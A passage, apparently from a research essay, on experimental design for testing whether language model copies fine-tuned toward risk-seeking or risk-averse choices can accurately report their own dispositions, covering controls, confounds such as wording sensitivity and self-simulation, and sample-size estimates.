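
Comparing copies trained to have opposite dispositions reveals any bias that affects every model, and asking opposite questions reveals a general tendency to say yes. The new question form reveals whether the copies' reports depend on the rating scale, but only if the copies report risk accurately on that scale. Otherwise, a result of 50% could also mean that they never learned to report risk at all.

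Average accuracy can't distinguish some self-knowledge (65%) from a loss of responsiveness to the question's wording caused by training (66%), but comparing both copies with the original model can help. If the copies have some self-knowledge, their answers shift away from the original's in opposite directions. If only the risk-averse copy has stopped responding to the wording, the risk-seeking copy still answers exactly as the original does.

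Training could also make one copy more responsive to the questions' wording and the other less, which would shift both copies' self-reports. Rewriting the questions to suggest caution would then distinguish between the explanations, as reversing the wording's lean did in the first logistic example.

Even a clear success would have more than one possible explanation. A copy trained on risky choices might describe everyone as risk-seeking, which the generic-subject control would reveal. It might also use self-simulation, imagining a choice between two lotteries and reporting what it would pick, in which case the answer would still depend on the model's own disposition.

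One pair of copies would be too little evidence, because a single training run can have odd side effects. Training two copies for each of 50 dispositions and asking each copy two questions would give 200 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the average accuracy would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 65% from 50%. Answers about the same disposition are probably correlated, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger.
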